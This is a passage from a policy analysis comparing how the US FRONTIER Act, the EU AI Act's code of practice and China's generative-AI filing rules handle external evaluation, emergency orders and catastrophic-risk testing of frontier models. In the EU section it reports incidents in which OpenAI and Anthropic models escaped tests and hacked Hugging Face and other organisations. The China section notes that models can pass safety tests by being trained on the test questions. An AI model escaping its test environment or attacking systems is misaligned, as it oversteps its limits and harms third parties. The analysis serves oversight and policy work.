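The narrower list omits public safety. This is a drawback because an IVO may learn exactly which questions get a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and public safety is the best reason to restrict copies of that record. The gap may matter little in practice, since a developer could probably call the record confidential business information, and model weights are plainly trade secrets. Even so, the bill sets fewer explicit security rules for the evaluator with the deepest access than for any other.

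### From an assessment to an emergency order

An IVO sets its own reporting schedule but must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften the findings before the government sees them. The report covers the developer's internal use of its models as well as their release.

The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done, or plans to do, about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether those actions are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publish a redacted version of the assessment. If an official thinks the redactions go too far, the Under Secretary must review them.

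An IVO must also issue a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for example because a model has developed new abilities. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, including after an accident or a significant change to a model.

For most problems the process stops there. The developer must respond to the IVO's recommendations, but the bill sets no penalty for failing to carry them out. A company could respond on time every six months that it planned to do very little, and the IVO could say that this was inadequate. The published report might embarrass the company, and lawyers could cite it after an accident, but the bill gives the Under Secretary no express power to order the company to fix the problem.

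The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* counts it as a strength that the Commerce Department would intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have tools to close gaps in a developer's safeguards before then. Fathom has the better argument, because an IVO's main advantage over an accident investigator is that it can find a weakness while there is still time to repair it. A government that can act only in an emergency wastes much of that time.

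The bill's emergency provisions are much stronger. If an IVO finds that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. This power covers every frontier developer, including those too small to need an IVO.

The first order is provisional and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, which the Secretary must hold and decide within 30 days. After that decision, the Secretary has at most a week to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed, but each renewal requires a new written finding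 based on the facts at that time. Violating an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can lead to ten years in prison.

A developer cannot challenge a provisional order in court until a final order follows, except on constitutional grounds. If no final order follows, the developer could lose 45 days of sales without a judge ever considering whether the Secretary was right. The draft bill that Anthropic promoted would instead require the department to persuade a judge before it halts a release. This protects developers better, but it could take too long if a model is already helping someone attack a power grid.

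The bill also defines an emergency loosely. An "imminent catastrophic risk" is a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is any foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. A model that creates a small but real risk today arguably poses a "present" catastrophic risk, even if no disaster is near. Judges would probably give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but a Secretary who wanted to stop a particular company could exploit the wording during the 45 days before judges become involved.

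### When is mitigation "acceptable"?

IVOs would judge whether developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $20 billion and has a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that costs $500 billion. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the benefits outweigh the risk and the mitigation is acceptable. Now suppose a new safeguard costing $10 million would cut that chance to 0.1%. It would reduce the expected loss by $4.5 billion, but the standard does not require it because the benefits already outweigh the risk. A test that compared the cost of each further safeguard with the harm it would prevent would require this one.

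The standard also permits more risk from more useful models. If the benefits in the example were ten times larger, the developer could let the chance of the attack rise almost tenfold, and the benefits would outweigh the risks by even more than before. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but the patient who may benefit from a drug bears most of its risk, whereas a catastrophe caused by an AI model could kill people who never used it.

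IVOs would also have to estimate quantities that no one can measure well. In the same example, an evaluator who put the chance of an attack at 0.01% would calculate an expected loss of $50 million and pass the model easily. One who put it at 5% would calculate $25 billion and fail it. Both evaluators might be honest, and the developer could hire the more optimistic one. Forecasting a model's benefits takes a different skill, and an IVO would probably depend on the developer's own projections.

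Some weighing is unavoidable, since a rule that tolerated no catastrophic risk might prohibit every frontier model. The Under Secretary could also use the minimum requirements for assessments to make the standard stricter and more predictable, for instance by specifying how IVOs should handle uncertain probabilities. As the bill stands, though, a developer can meet the "acceptable" standard while leaving out a cheap safeguard that would prevent many deaths.

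### Release without a finished evaluation

The bill does not require a developer to wait for an external evaluation before releasing a model. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. As under the state laws, it writes this report itself and need only disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators.

As in Illinois, the timing of reports does not depend on releases. If a developer released a much more capable model a month after an IVO's report, the next regular report might be five months away. The IVO has continuing access, so it might examine the model before release and issue a supplemental report if it found that the developer's safeguards had become inadequate. The developer could still release the model unless the Secretary of Commerce issued an emergency order.

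Large developers must also register with the Under Secretary each year, but registration, as in Illinois, does not depend on safety.

IVO assessments would also start late. The duty to retain an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on a client. If the bill became law in March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August 2027. If the first qualified IVO received its licence in March 2028, very large developers would have until March 2029 to hire one, and the first assessment might not arrive until that autumn.

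### A shortage of evaluators

The delayed start is sensible because the field has only a few hundred specialists. The more strictly the Under Secretary interprets independence from the industry, the fewer of them an IVO could employ. The bill lets IVOs subcontract specialised work, but subcontractors must meet the same conflict-of-interest rules.

A shortage of IVOs would not directly delay releases, since no release depends on an assessment. But the one-year period starts for every very large developer once a single IVO is licensed, even if that IVO has room for only one client. If five companies needed an IVO and the only one had room for three, the other two would be breaking the law and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The bill has no exemption for a developer that cannot find an evaluator, although a court could impose a smaller penalty. An overstretched IVO might also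 accept all five clients and assess each of them badly.

IVOs may also have too few customers. Only a handful of companies are likely to have spent $10 billion on AI in three years, so an IVO might have only two clients and could lose half its income by offending one. More IVOs would ease the shortage but leave each with fewer clients.

The bill addresses this mainly through a yearly review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The review must report how many IVOs hold licences, whether they can meet demand, and what keeps new ones out of the market. It must also cover how independent IVOs are from the industry and what changes would protect that independence. The review would give Congress early notice of a shortage, but the office can only make recommendations. It would be more useful to a developer facing a fine if the Under Secretary could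 extend a deadline when no suitable IVO has capacity.

The licensing office could become a bottleneck. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* lists the work the bill assigns to the Under Secretary, from writing regulations to setting up channels for incident reports. Much of it is due within 180 days. The bill creates the post in a single line of its definitions. It lets the Under Secretary charge developers registration fees but provides no other funding for the office. Without enough technical staff, the Under Secretary might license IVOs slowly or approve plans without much scrutiny.

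### State laws and the November revision

The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This is federal preemption, where a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. California's SB 813 might survive, because it places no obligation on developers.

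The July clause covers fewer subjects than the one in the June draft, but it has no end date. The June clause would have put a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models. In response, 203 state lawmakers in 42 states wrote a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

It would also take effect as soon as the bill became law, while the federal duty to publish a safety framework would begin a year later. California developers could therefore stop complying with SB 53 long before federal rules replaced it. AVERI wants the bill to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. This change would be easy to draft and would remove a gap that serves no obvious purpose.

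The July bill also dropped the June draft's protections for whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes more precisely that employees, like any member of the public, could report a safety incident to the Under Secretary, but that nothing in the bill would stop their employer from firing them for it. Evaluators depend on frank interviews with staff, so this omission also weakens the audits.

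On November 19, Trahan's office published a summary of a revised bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revision changes the preemption clause to a federal floor, so more protective state laws would survive. The revision would also expand incident reporting, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Developers would face new disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

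The floor would matter most in California because it would let the state adopt the independent testing throughout development that Newsom's experts recommended in November. The July text would prevent this. Courts might still have to decide whether the state or federal law is more protective if, for example, the state law covers more companies but gives auditors less access.

Industry would lose much of what it hoped to gain from the bill, because a federal floor would not guarantee uniform rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, telling a December 1 panel that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections,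 after which ordinary legal rules could settle direct conflicts. Butler's approach could give companies much of the uniformity they want, because states have less reason to add their own rules when federal rules are strong.

### Prospects in Congress

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and sent part of it to the Science Committee as well. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and said a combined AI package might reach a floor vote in December. By late November, Trahan was rewriting the bill, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan's office had not released the full text.

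A member would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, which may help a version with a federal floor. But a bill needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If Trahan goes ahead without Obernolte, the revised bill may pass the House more easily than the July one but have less chance of becoming law.

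## The European Union: outside evaluators under the AI Act's code of practice

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model before any outsider had finished examining it. The European Union expects outside testers to evaluate models before release, but this is part of a voluntary code of practice with two exceptions, one of them broad. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has also been able to evaluate a model itself, even without the developer's consent.

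### How a voluntary code supports a legal duty

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries such a risk, a threshold one-tenth of the usual American one. Developers of these models must evaluate them, carry out adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity (Uuk 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). The Act does not require outsiders to do any of the testing.

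That requirement comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft the Code, and the Commission has confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. A developer that signs can cite the Code to show officials how it meets its legal duties, although under the Code's terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

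A developer that does not sign the code has the same legal duties and must show by other appropriate methods that it meets them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It might submit thorough in-house tests and argue that the Act requires nothing more, but the Commission seems unlikely to accept this. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in November 2026 that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her claim goes further than the Act's wording, so a court may have to decide how far a voluntary code can define a legal duty.

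Most leading Western developers have signed the code. The Commission's list of signatories, which AI for Less Suffering quotes, includes Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter. Anthropic is also on the list, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and no large Chinese developer was among the original signatories.

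### Outside testing before release

Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment before they place a model on the EU market, and both their own staff and outside evaluators must test the model. They must normally repeat the assessment every six months for their most capable models. They must also repeat it when something undermines the earlier conclusions, such as a serious incident or new tools that make the model more capable. Unlike the Code, Illinois ties audits to the calendar rather than to a model's release.

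The outside evaluators test models for each of the four kinds of risk that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The developer, not the outside testers, decides whether to release the model. It sets criteria for acceptable risk in its own safety framework, judges whether the risk meets them, and promises to go ahead only if it does. If the testers find a dangerous ability, the developer can still conclude that its filters reduce the risk enough. It must then explain its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, including whether and how the testers' findings influenced it.

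An outside evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk concerned and experience testing models. It must have appropriate security procedures and agree to protect any confidential information it needs to see. The Code defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaching conclusions free from its control. The developer still chooses the evaluator, as large online platforms choose their auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Code does not specify when fees amount to financial dependence. An evaluator that earns 2% of its income from one developer is surely independent and one that earns 80% is surely not, but many specialist groups could fall in between.

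### Access, time and resources

The Code is much more specific about access than the American laws and bills. Samwald and colleagues say evaluators should be able to examine, where appropriate, such things as the model's internal activity, the raw scores from which it picks each word, and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Evaluators should also get a version with as few safety measures as possible, because a tester who gets only refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed them.

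Developers must also give evaluators relevant information, such as earlier test results, and enough computing power and engineering help to run the tests properly. Under the Code, 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass a particular test.

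Much of this depends on what counts as "adequate" or "appropriate". A developer could decide that ordinary remote access is adequate for testing hacking ability, and an evaluator who disagreed would have no way to appeal under the Code. Researchers have proposed a scale of access levels to make the wording more precise.

The AI Office can at least find out what access evaluators received, because the developer must describe it in a report on the model. The report must also include any available reports from the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and explain why the developer chose them. The AI Office gets this report without redactions, except any that national security laws require, whereas officials in Illinois may see only what the developer chooses not to redact.

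The report is normally due by the time of release. But a developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim version need not contain the evaluators' reports, so officials might first read a worrying evaluation three weeks after the model's release.

The code calls for outside testing to continue after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safety measures. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally may not delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days.

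### The exception for similarly safe models

A developer can skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result. To qualify, the new model must not create a materially different risk scenario. It must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. It must also have no known difference from the reference that would materially increase the risk.

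Suppose outsiders tested a developer's flagship model in spring, and in autumn the developer prepares a smaller version with the same safeguards. The flagship scored 62% on a virology benchmark and 40% on a hacking benchmark, while the smaller model scores 47% and 31%. The developer can release the smaller model without outside testing, which is reasonable because testers would probably learn little from it. If extra training in programming had raised the smaller model's hacking score to 50%, the developer would need outside evaluators for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons, because models are compared separately for each risk.

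This exception is fairly narrow. A new flagship model usually scores higher than the previous one, so developers can rarely use the exception for the models that most need testing. They also can't easily use it to release a series of slightly more capable models without outside testing. A reference model released since the Code's publication must have completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped outside testing because of its similarity to another arguably has not.

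Benchmarks are the weak point of this comparison, because the newer model and the reference model could both score 98% on a test even if one were much more capable. The developer makes the comparison itself but must justify the result to the AI Office. If the reference model later proves unsafe, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The Code does not expressly require the developer to withdraw the newer model in the meantime.

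### The exception for a failed search

A developer can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it fails to appoint qualified ones despite an early search. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. It must also allow for the extra uncertainty from the lack of outside testing when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

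Suppose a developer plans to release a new flagship model on October 15. In early August it publishes a call for experts in biological risk, and three groups apply. One has poor security, another has never tested an AI model, and the third is qualified but cannot start until November. The developer records this, allows a wider safety margin, explains the situation to the AI Office and releases the model on schedule.

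The Code does not clearly require the developer to wait for the third group. It sets no minimum fee, so a developer could make an unattractive offer and then report that no qualified group accepted. The exception is therefore wide, and it applies even to the most dangerous models. The AI Office could object that a search designed to fail was not genuine. A company that has worked with METR or the British institute for years would also struggle to explain why it could not find a qualified evaluator.

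Some allowance for the shortage of evaluators is necessary, and the FRONTIER Act has the opposite fault of making none. The Code could avoid both problems by letting the developer release in October only if it booked the third group for November. The Code's rule on free access after release partly serves this purpose, because it applies even when the search for evaluators fails, but it does not guarantee that anyone will test for a particular risk by a particular date.

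The shortage of evaluators may get worse. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's drafters say they assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would have these duties. Because the number of models above the 10^25 threshold is growing quickly, they urged the Commission to narrow the group to developers at the frontier. If the Commission does not, evaluators may spend much of their time on models that pose little catastrophic risk, and developers of the most capable models may find it easier to say that no evaluator was available.

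### The Commission's power to evaluate a model itself

Until August 2026, the Commission relied on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. After four or five meetings, Anthropic had not offered access to Mythos, which the British institute had already tested. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission would ensure it received access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began.

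Those powers began on August 2. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the information it has gathered is not enough to establish whether the developer complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

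*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes further. It lets the European Commission ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company cannot see which weaknesses officials are looking for. The Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act leave open whether an evaluator may see the weights. The EU regulation allows this for evaluations by the Commission, but it does not extend the same right to the evaluators that developers appoint under the Code.

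The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation for it. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. If it did, the Commission would lose many of the people with the most experience of frontier models. The developer may object to an expert and give its reasons, but the Commission makes the choice.

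### The scientific panel

The Act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts to support the AI Office. The panel can issue a "qualified alert" about a model's systemic risks, which gives the AI Office a specific reason to evaluate the model but does not oblige it to do so. The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without an open call, which could save weeks in an urgent case.

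One member of the panel is Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code's safety chapter. Virkkunen convened the panel on October 9, 2026, to discuss that summer's incidents. On the panel's advice, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

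### Restrictions and fines

The Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it recalled. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. To do so, it needs a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. The danger alone is not enough, but a developer that released a dangerous model with weak safeguards would probably have broken its duty to reduce systemic risks. The regulation sets no maximum length for such an order, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would last at most 45 days.

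Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

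Staffing may limit these powers more than the law does. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The Code's drafters had called for 100 staff in the Office's AI safety unit alone and 200 people in all to implement the Act. A thorough evaluation of one frontier model could occupy a specialist team for weeks, so the Commission will probably have to rely on developers' outside evaluators for most models and save its own evaluations for cases of serious doubt.

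### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first major use of the new powers concerns models that escaped from tests. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and at the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

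On September 1 the Commission confirmed that it had sent more than 30 AI companies requests for information about safety and security and about copyright, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Virkkunen later said that the questions to the largest companies covered how they had used external experts to test their models. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the breaches.

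It sent both companies further questions on November 6, including how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. ECO reported that Virkkunen acknowledged the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and said that companies do not always know what their agents are doing. This is a good reason for outside evaluation, since a regulator that relies on developers' reports cannot learn about incidents the developers missed.

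As of early December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open them that month but might delay the decision until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could increase tension with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

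### Does the Act cover models that are still in testing?

The companies' strongest defence may be that the Act did not apply. It exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market, as MLex (2026) reports, and some lawyers conclude that it does not cover a model still in testing. But a developer that loses control of a model while testing it for hacking ability cannot easily rely on the exemption if customers are already using that model.

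A Commission official gave Punto Informatico a narrower reading of the exemption. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, the official said, but the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

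The official's reading would let the Commission punish a developer after an escape but not check the test environment beforehand, when an outside evaluator might still find the weakness. It would also make whether the law applies depend on where the damage happens. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that developers had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act but may not have to report future ones.

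OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, which calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including during development. But the Code exists to show how developers can meet the Act's duties, so it probably cannot create a duty where the Act does not apply.

The Commission would have a stronger case if it focused on models already on the market. Under the Code, a serious incident involving one model can oblige the developer to reassess any similar model. If an unreleased model similar to one on the market escaped, the Commission could ask why the developer still considered the released model safe, and could expect a new assessment with outside evaluators. This would not help with an unreleased model far more capable than anything its developer sells, although a check before testing would be most valuable for such a model.

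## China: security assessment and filing before public release

In China, a company must assess most generative AI services and file them with the state before opening them to the public. The European Union, by contrast, lets a developer release a model even if it cannot find an outside evaluator. Companies in China have worked for more than three years under a rule that makes release depend on government permission, as some American proposals would. But the assessment mostly concerns what a chatbot says and barely covers catastrophic risk.

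### Which services must file

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and several other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. An earlier draft would have made every provider apply for a security assessment before serving the public. Article 17 of the final version limits this requirement to services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023), meaning those that could sway opinion or help people organise. The phrase is broad in practice, and *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide for foreign companies, includes coding assistants and music generators among the products that may have to file.

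A company that develops, fine-tunes or hosts its own model must complete a full filing with the national regulator. A company whose product just calls a model that another company has already filed needs only a lighter registration with the local office.

Offering a model to the public triggers the duty, regardless of the model's computing power or the company's revenue. A start-up must therefore complete the assessment even for a modest chatbot, while a laboratory can skip it for a far more capable model that it keeps in-house.

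### The tests in the national standard

The Measures require an assessment but leave the method to technical standards. In February 2024 TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, available in English from AGORA. The document directed providers to assess their own services and submit the report when they filed.

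A national standard based on that document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. A standards vendor's listing, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), classes it as "recommended", so it is not formally compulsory. But the standard's introduction says it supports filing, and a company that ignored it would struggle to persuade officials that its assessment was adequate. The EU's voluntary code supports a legal duty in much the same way.

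The standard lists 31 risks. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes the full list. Eight risks concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, separatism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Twelve are commercial wrongs or violations of people's rights, including copyright infringement, defamation and breach of privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medical advice.

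An evaluator checks both the training data and the model's answers:

| What the evaluator checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions designed to provoke risky content | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
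| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

Only the 90% pass mark is in the standard's main requirements. The others come from an appendix of reference methods. The 90% applies to the model's answers before any filter removes the bad ones.

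The last test prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. Its question bank must cover subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the model has to discuss them acceptably.

Evaluators also inspect records for evidence that the company had permission to use personal information, checked its model for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour) and trained the people who label its data. A service complies with an item only if it meets every expected result, so two evaluators should agree more often than two Illinois auditors deciding whether a developer has "substantially complied".

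This consistency is worth less because developers write their own question banks. The standard only sets the number of questions and the risks they must cover, and calls for monthly updates. It also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, but does not call for a separate set for the final test. A model could therefore pass because it was trained on the test questions.

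### Who tests and who reviews

A developer can carry out the assessment itself or commission a third party, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The standard does not require an outside evaluator to be independent, so a company could hire a firm that depends on it for most of its income. The developers Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

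The company applies through its local cyberspace office, and the national CAC completes the filing. Officials can use the standard to test a model themselves, but the CAC does not say in its regular announcements how often they do so or how many applications they turn down. The mandatory outside check is therefore an official review of the company's report, which may or may not involve testing the model.

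The best public evidence about the quality of that review comes from police inspections of models and services that had already been filed or registered. On December 6, 2026, the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau reported on a year of these inspections. It found that more than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data, according to IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026). One leading developer had left the vetting and training of its outsourced data labellers entirely to a supplier and knew nothing about either, although the national standard makes the developer responsible for both.

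The police may have inspected companies they already suspected, so the 60% figure may not hold for the whole industry. Some companies may also have let their standards slip after filing. Even so, the problems are in areas the assessment is supposed to check, and a careful review should have caught some of them. The bureau called filing an entry procedure and "not proof of safety". It also complained that most operators still put their resources into making models say fewer wrong things, and lacked verifiable control over outputs and data. Companies can be expected to focus on reducing wrong answers when they must pass a test of them.

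### Scale and delay

By October 31, 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 applications that use filed models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The regulator completed 133 of the filings in September and October. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the filing total at 748 at the end of 2025. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en* (2026) notes that these figures count services, not models or companies.

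No other government described so far reviews as many AI services. China can do so because companies carry out most of the testing and officials check the results against a fixed list. If one specialist had to spend a week on each model, 133 services would take that person more than two and a half years, or a team of 15 about two months. China could probably do this for the few dozen most capable models, but its rules do not treat those models separately.

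Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the city's average wait for filing from four months to two by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Two months is still a long time for a developer that improves its model every few weeks. The standard partly allows for this by calling only for a new in-house assessment after an important update, but the public may soon be using a model quite different from the one officials reviewed.

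Foreign companies can face a longer process. *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026) reports that Apple won approval in July 2026 to offer its AI service on iPhones in China, and registered it separately for tablets and laptops in November. Chinese users were due to get the features in December. Apple also had to prepare the software, so the regulator may not have caused the whole delay after July. Apple had previously relied on other companies' models in China, but for this service it trained a language model specifically for the country with Alibaba's support.

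### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

The 31 risks do not include help with biological or chemical weapons, the ability to carry out a cyberattack, or a model's escape from human control. Some dangerous answers would still count as failures. For example, instructions for making a nerve agent would presumably fall under the listed risk of content "prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". But developers do not have to include any questions about nerve agents, and no part of the assessment measures how much a model could help someone make one.

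Chinese officials and experts do take these dangers seriously. In its first AI Safety Governance Framework, in September 2024, TC260 said that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Its second, a year later, covered the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that the framework is not binding but may preview later standards. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that a third version, released on September 14, 2026, updates the list of risks and the measures against them.

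Binding law has moved more slowly. China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2025). Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* explains that a new clause on AI promotes the technology and emphasises ethics and the monitoring and assessment of risk. The clause could support stricter tests in future, but it does not require developers to test for anything in particular.

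The most specific changes concern AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the CAC and two other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk and told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, said it would be the world's first such standard. The standard could add loss of control to compulsory testing, depending on the final text.

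Other new tests cover more ordinary problems. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark, begun in July, that addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

Adding weapons to the existing list of risks would not be enough, because the 90% pass mark is an average over all the risks. Suppose the standard added 50 questions on biological weapons, the minimum it now sets for each of the political and discrimination risks. A random sample of 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that gave dangerous help on all 25 and answered everything else well would score 97.5% and pass. An average may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, where one failure does limited harm, but for catastrophic risks regulators would need a separate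 pass mark for each risk and testers who try to find the worst the model can do.

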